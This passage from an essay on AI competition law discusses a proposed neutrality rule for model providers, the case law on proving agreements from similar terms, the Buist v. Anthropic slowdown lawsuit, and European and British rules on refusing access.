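Anthropic's cut-off damaged Windsurf even though alternatives existed, but Windsurf survived. Ramzanali and Rajan report that Anthropic gave it less than five days' notice and that some frustrated users left for competing tools. By November 2025, under new owners, Windsurf offered more than 20 models, including Claude.

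### The Vanderbilt neutrality rule

Ramzanali and Rajan propose a law to stop this. It would bar a provider from unreasonably discriminating between "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, access or quality, and would count the provider's own apps as customers. The wording comes from a 1934 law on telephone companies. The provider could still charge more for faster service, as long as it offered that service on the open market.

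Their draft would also bar a provider from favouring its own apps when computing power is scarce, charging customers for switching to another model, or using private information from a customer's app to compete with it. The provider would have to publish its prices and its reasons for refusing service. It could still turn away foreign adversaries and companies under sanctions, and act against fraud and security threats.

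Congress could pass such a law, the FTC could try to write a similar rule, a court could order neutrality after an antitrust case, or companies could adopt it voluntarily. Ramzanali and Rajan prefer a law because they expect an FTC rule to be challenged in court and think companies have little reason to restrain themselves. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) repeated the call in May in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. Brookings supports the rule but thought Congress was unlikely to act in the current political climate.

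The proposal largely answers one of the objections in *Trinko*, that a judge who orders a company to share something it has never sold has to invent a price. AI providers already publish prices for API access, so a regulator could require the same price for everyone.

That doesn't help with the provider's own apps, which don't pay the published price. Suppose a heavy user of a $100-a-month coding tool uses $150 worth of model access at API prices, which costs the provider $60 to supply. The provider makes $40 on that user, but a start-up that buys through the API and charges the same $100 loses $50. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), the start-up has no remedy in American antitrust law unless the provider had a duty to sell to it. The Vanderbilt rule might give it one, but a regulator would then have to decide what the provider should charge itself, and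 the Court thought judges would do that kind of work badly.

The objection about investment is also serious. A company that has to share scarce computing power equally with its competitors may build less of it. It may also stop selling through an API and keep its best model for its own products, because the draft covers only companies that offer a model.

The draft has two other weaknesses. It sets no minimum company size, and it defines a foundation model so broadly that a five-person company selling a spam filter might have to comply. It also doesn't address distillation. A provider could argue that a company training a rival model on the API's answers isn't similarly situated to a bank that uses the API to answer customers' questions. That seems right, but a court or regulator would have to decide. The exception for fraud would cover fake accounts but not a developer that distilled a model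 openly.

If Anthropic lets banks compare Claude with other models, the rule might require it to explain why OpenAI can't. But the rule wouldn't affect benchmark restrictions that apply equally to every customer, like those of Luma and Fireworks.

### Why similar terms don't prove an agreement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the maker of Grok all ban some competitive uses of their models. If they had agreed with each other to impose these bans, a challenger could use Section 1 of the Sherman Act and would have a much easier case. But similar terms are weak evidence of an agreement.

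The leading decision is *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Customers accused the big regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories and to obstruct newcomers, mainly because the companies had all behaved the same way. The Supreme Court dismissed the case before the customers could demand internal documents. It held that a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement. The companies' similar behavior did not plausibly suggest one, because each had obvious reasons of its own to act as it did.

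Each AI provider also has its own reason to ban distillation. The ban drives away few customers, since few want to train a rival model, and it makes sense whatever the other providers do. Companies sometimes adopt terms because they are industry standard, as Databricks did with its DeWitt clause. The differences between the AI providers' bans also suggest that nobody coordinated them.

Stronger evidence could come from emails, a witness, or conduct that would make no sense without an agreement. Suppose three providers met in March and all banned published benchmarks in April. A company with a good model normally wants people to see its scores, and if it were the only one to ban benchmarks, it might lose customers to its competitors. If all three took that risk at the same time, a court could more easily infer that each knew the others would do the same. Identical wording would add little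 evidence of an agreement, because anyone can copy a public contract.

In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking each to impose conditions on other cinemas. The letter named all the recipients, so each knew the others had received it. The Supreme Court accepted this knowledge and the way the distributors then acted together as evidence of an agreement.

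Competitors' attendance at the same meetings isn't enough to prove that they agreed to match terms. In 2015, the Ninth Circuit dismissed a case against guitar makers that had adopted similar policies on advertised prices while attending the same trade shows. The court noted that a powerful retailer had pressed each of them to adopt the policy, so each had a reason to do so without an agreement.

### Decisions that rivals make together

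Antitrust law is stricter when companies agree on a restriction than when one company adopts it alone. Under *Trinko*, a small developer has little chance of forcing Anthropic to let it test Claude. But if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to bar outsiders from running comparisons, or from publishing the results, they would risk a case under Section 1.

The three companies' planned standards body could face this problem over membership. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), newspapers that shared a news service had rules that let members make it very hard for local competitors to join. The Supreme Court struck the rules down, even though the law did not require anyone to share news with every paper that asked. A testing body whose members could keep out competitors would closely resemble that arrangement, and admitting any developer that met published security standards would greatly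 reduce the antitrust risk.

Sharing warnings about suspicious customers carries less risk. In the 1920s, American cement makers told each other about builders who cheated them on price by ordering more cement than a job needed. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1925 because it helped the sellers prevent fraud and each still made its own decisions. AI providers could probably share details of fake accounts on the same basis. An agreement to suspend everyone on a shared list would be harder to defend, particularly if the list included a university group that one provider had mistaken for a distiller.

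### *Buist v. Anthropic*

A pending lawsuit may test how much public cooperation between AI developers counts as an agreement. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the maker of Grok in federal court in California. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their models. The suit does not challenge competitive-use bans or benchmark restrictions.

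The alleged agreement began on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals the same day, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses.

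That is still more evidence than similar contracts would provide. In *Twombly* the customers had to infer an agreement from what the companies did, while in *Buist* the plaintiffs can point to a proposal and replies to it. But when Musk replied "Dario is right", he agreed with the essay without promising to act on it. Altman's reply is more useful to the plaintiffs because they allege that he also committed OpenAI to the first step of the plan.

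Amodei wrote that the government would need to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety discussions, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The complaint treats these statements as proof that the companies knew the risk. They are weak evidence, because careful companies also ask about waivers for conduct that turns out to be legal.

The plaintiffs also have to show harm. They argue that subscribers pay the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition. According to Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, the plaintiffs concede in their complaint that no effect on products has appeared yet. When Levine updated his account on 3 October, no defendant had responded. Their responses were due in mid-October, and the court had set the first case conference for 23 December.

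ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft over its exclusive cloud deal with OpenAI. The judge dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

If *Buist* survives, companies may become more nervous about agreeing on anything, including common rules for testing each other's models. A testing agreement is quite different from the kind at issue in *Buist* because it gives buyers more information and doesn't limit what anyone sells, but a cautious lawyer might still want a waiver first.

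### European and British law

A customer who loses access has a better chance under European law. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position, and courts presume that a company with a market share of at least 50% is dominant, barring exceptional circumstances. Menlo's 55% would therefore be enough for that presumption if the share were similar in the market a European regulator defined.

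The closest precedent is *Commercial Solvents* (1974). An American company sold a raw material to Zoja, an Italian firm that used it to make a tuberculosis drug. The supplier then decided to sell the drug itself and stopped supplying Zoja. The EU Court of Justice held that this was an abuse. A start-up whose contract-review tool ran on Claude could make almost the same complaint if Anthropic launched its own tool and cut off the start-up's access. The start-up would have to prove that Anthropic was dominant and that losing Claude threatened its business.

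The Court later made it harder for companies to win access they had never had. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The Court said a refusal would be an abuse only if the network was indispensable, the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the newspaper, and the owner had no objective justification.

In February 2025 the Court relaxed that test for platforms. Google had refused to make an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The Court held that when a dominant company has built a platform for others to use, refusing access can be an abuse even if the platform isn't indispensable. AI providers offer APIs for other companies to build on, so this reasoning could apply to them quite directly. A provider could still refuse for good reasons such as security,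 and it would have a strong argument for refusing a customer that was distilling its model.

European regulators have also imposed something like the Vanderbilt rule on individual companies. Ramzanali and Rajan cite the European Commission's 2022 decision on Amazon, which had given its own retail business an unfair advantage over other sellers on its site. Amazon promised to treat those sellers equally when choosing which offer to feature and to stop using their private data to compete with them.

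Article 101 covers "concerted practices" as well as formal agreements. Similar terms don't prove a concerted practice if there is another plausible explanation, but rivals can break the rule by sharing confidential plans, even at a single meeting. Providers who discuss their future terms of service at a standards meeting would therefore take more risk under EU law than under US law. Small suppliers' own contracts carry less risk, because the EU generally exempts agreements between a supplier and a customer if neither has more than 30% of its market. Luma and Cognition could probably rely on that exemption.

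Britain's Competition Act 1998 contains similar prohibitions. British courts generally still follow the older European cases, including *Commercial Solvents*. The Android Auto ruling came after Britain left the EU, so British courts may consider it but don't have to follow it.

Britain also has a newer law that does not require proof of abuse. Since 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to designate very powerful digital companies and set rules for how they treat customers, including rules against discrimination. The CMA warned in 2024 that a few companies might come to dominate AI models. It could use this power to impose a neutrality rule on one of them. Its first designations, in October 2025, covered Google's search service and Apple's and Google's mobile platforms, but not the sale of AI models through an API.
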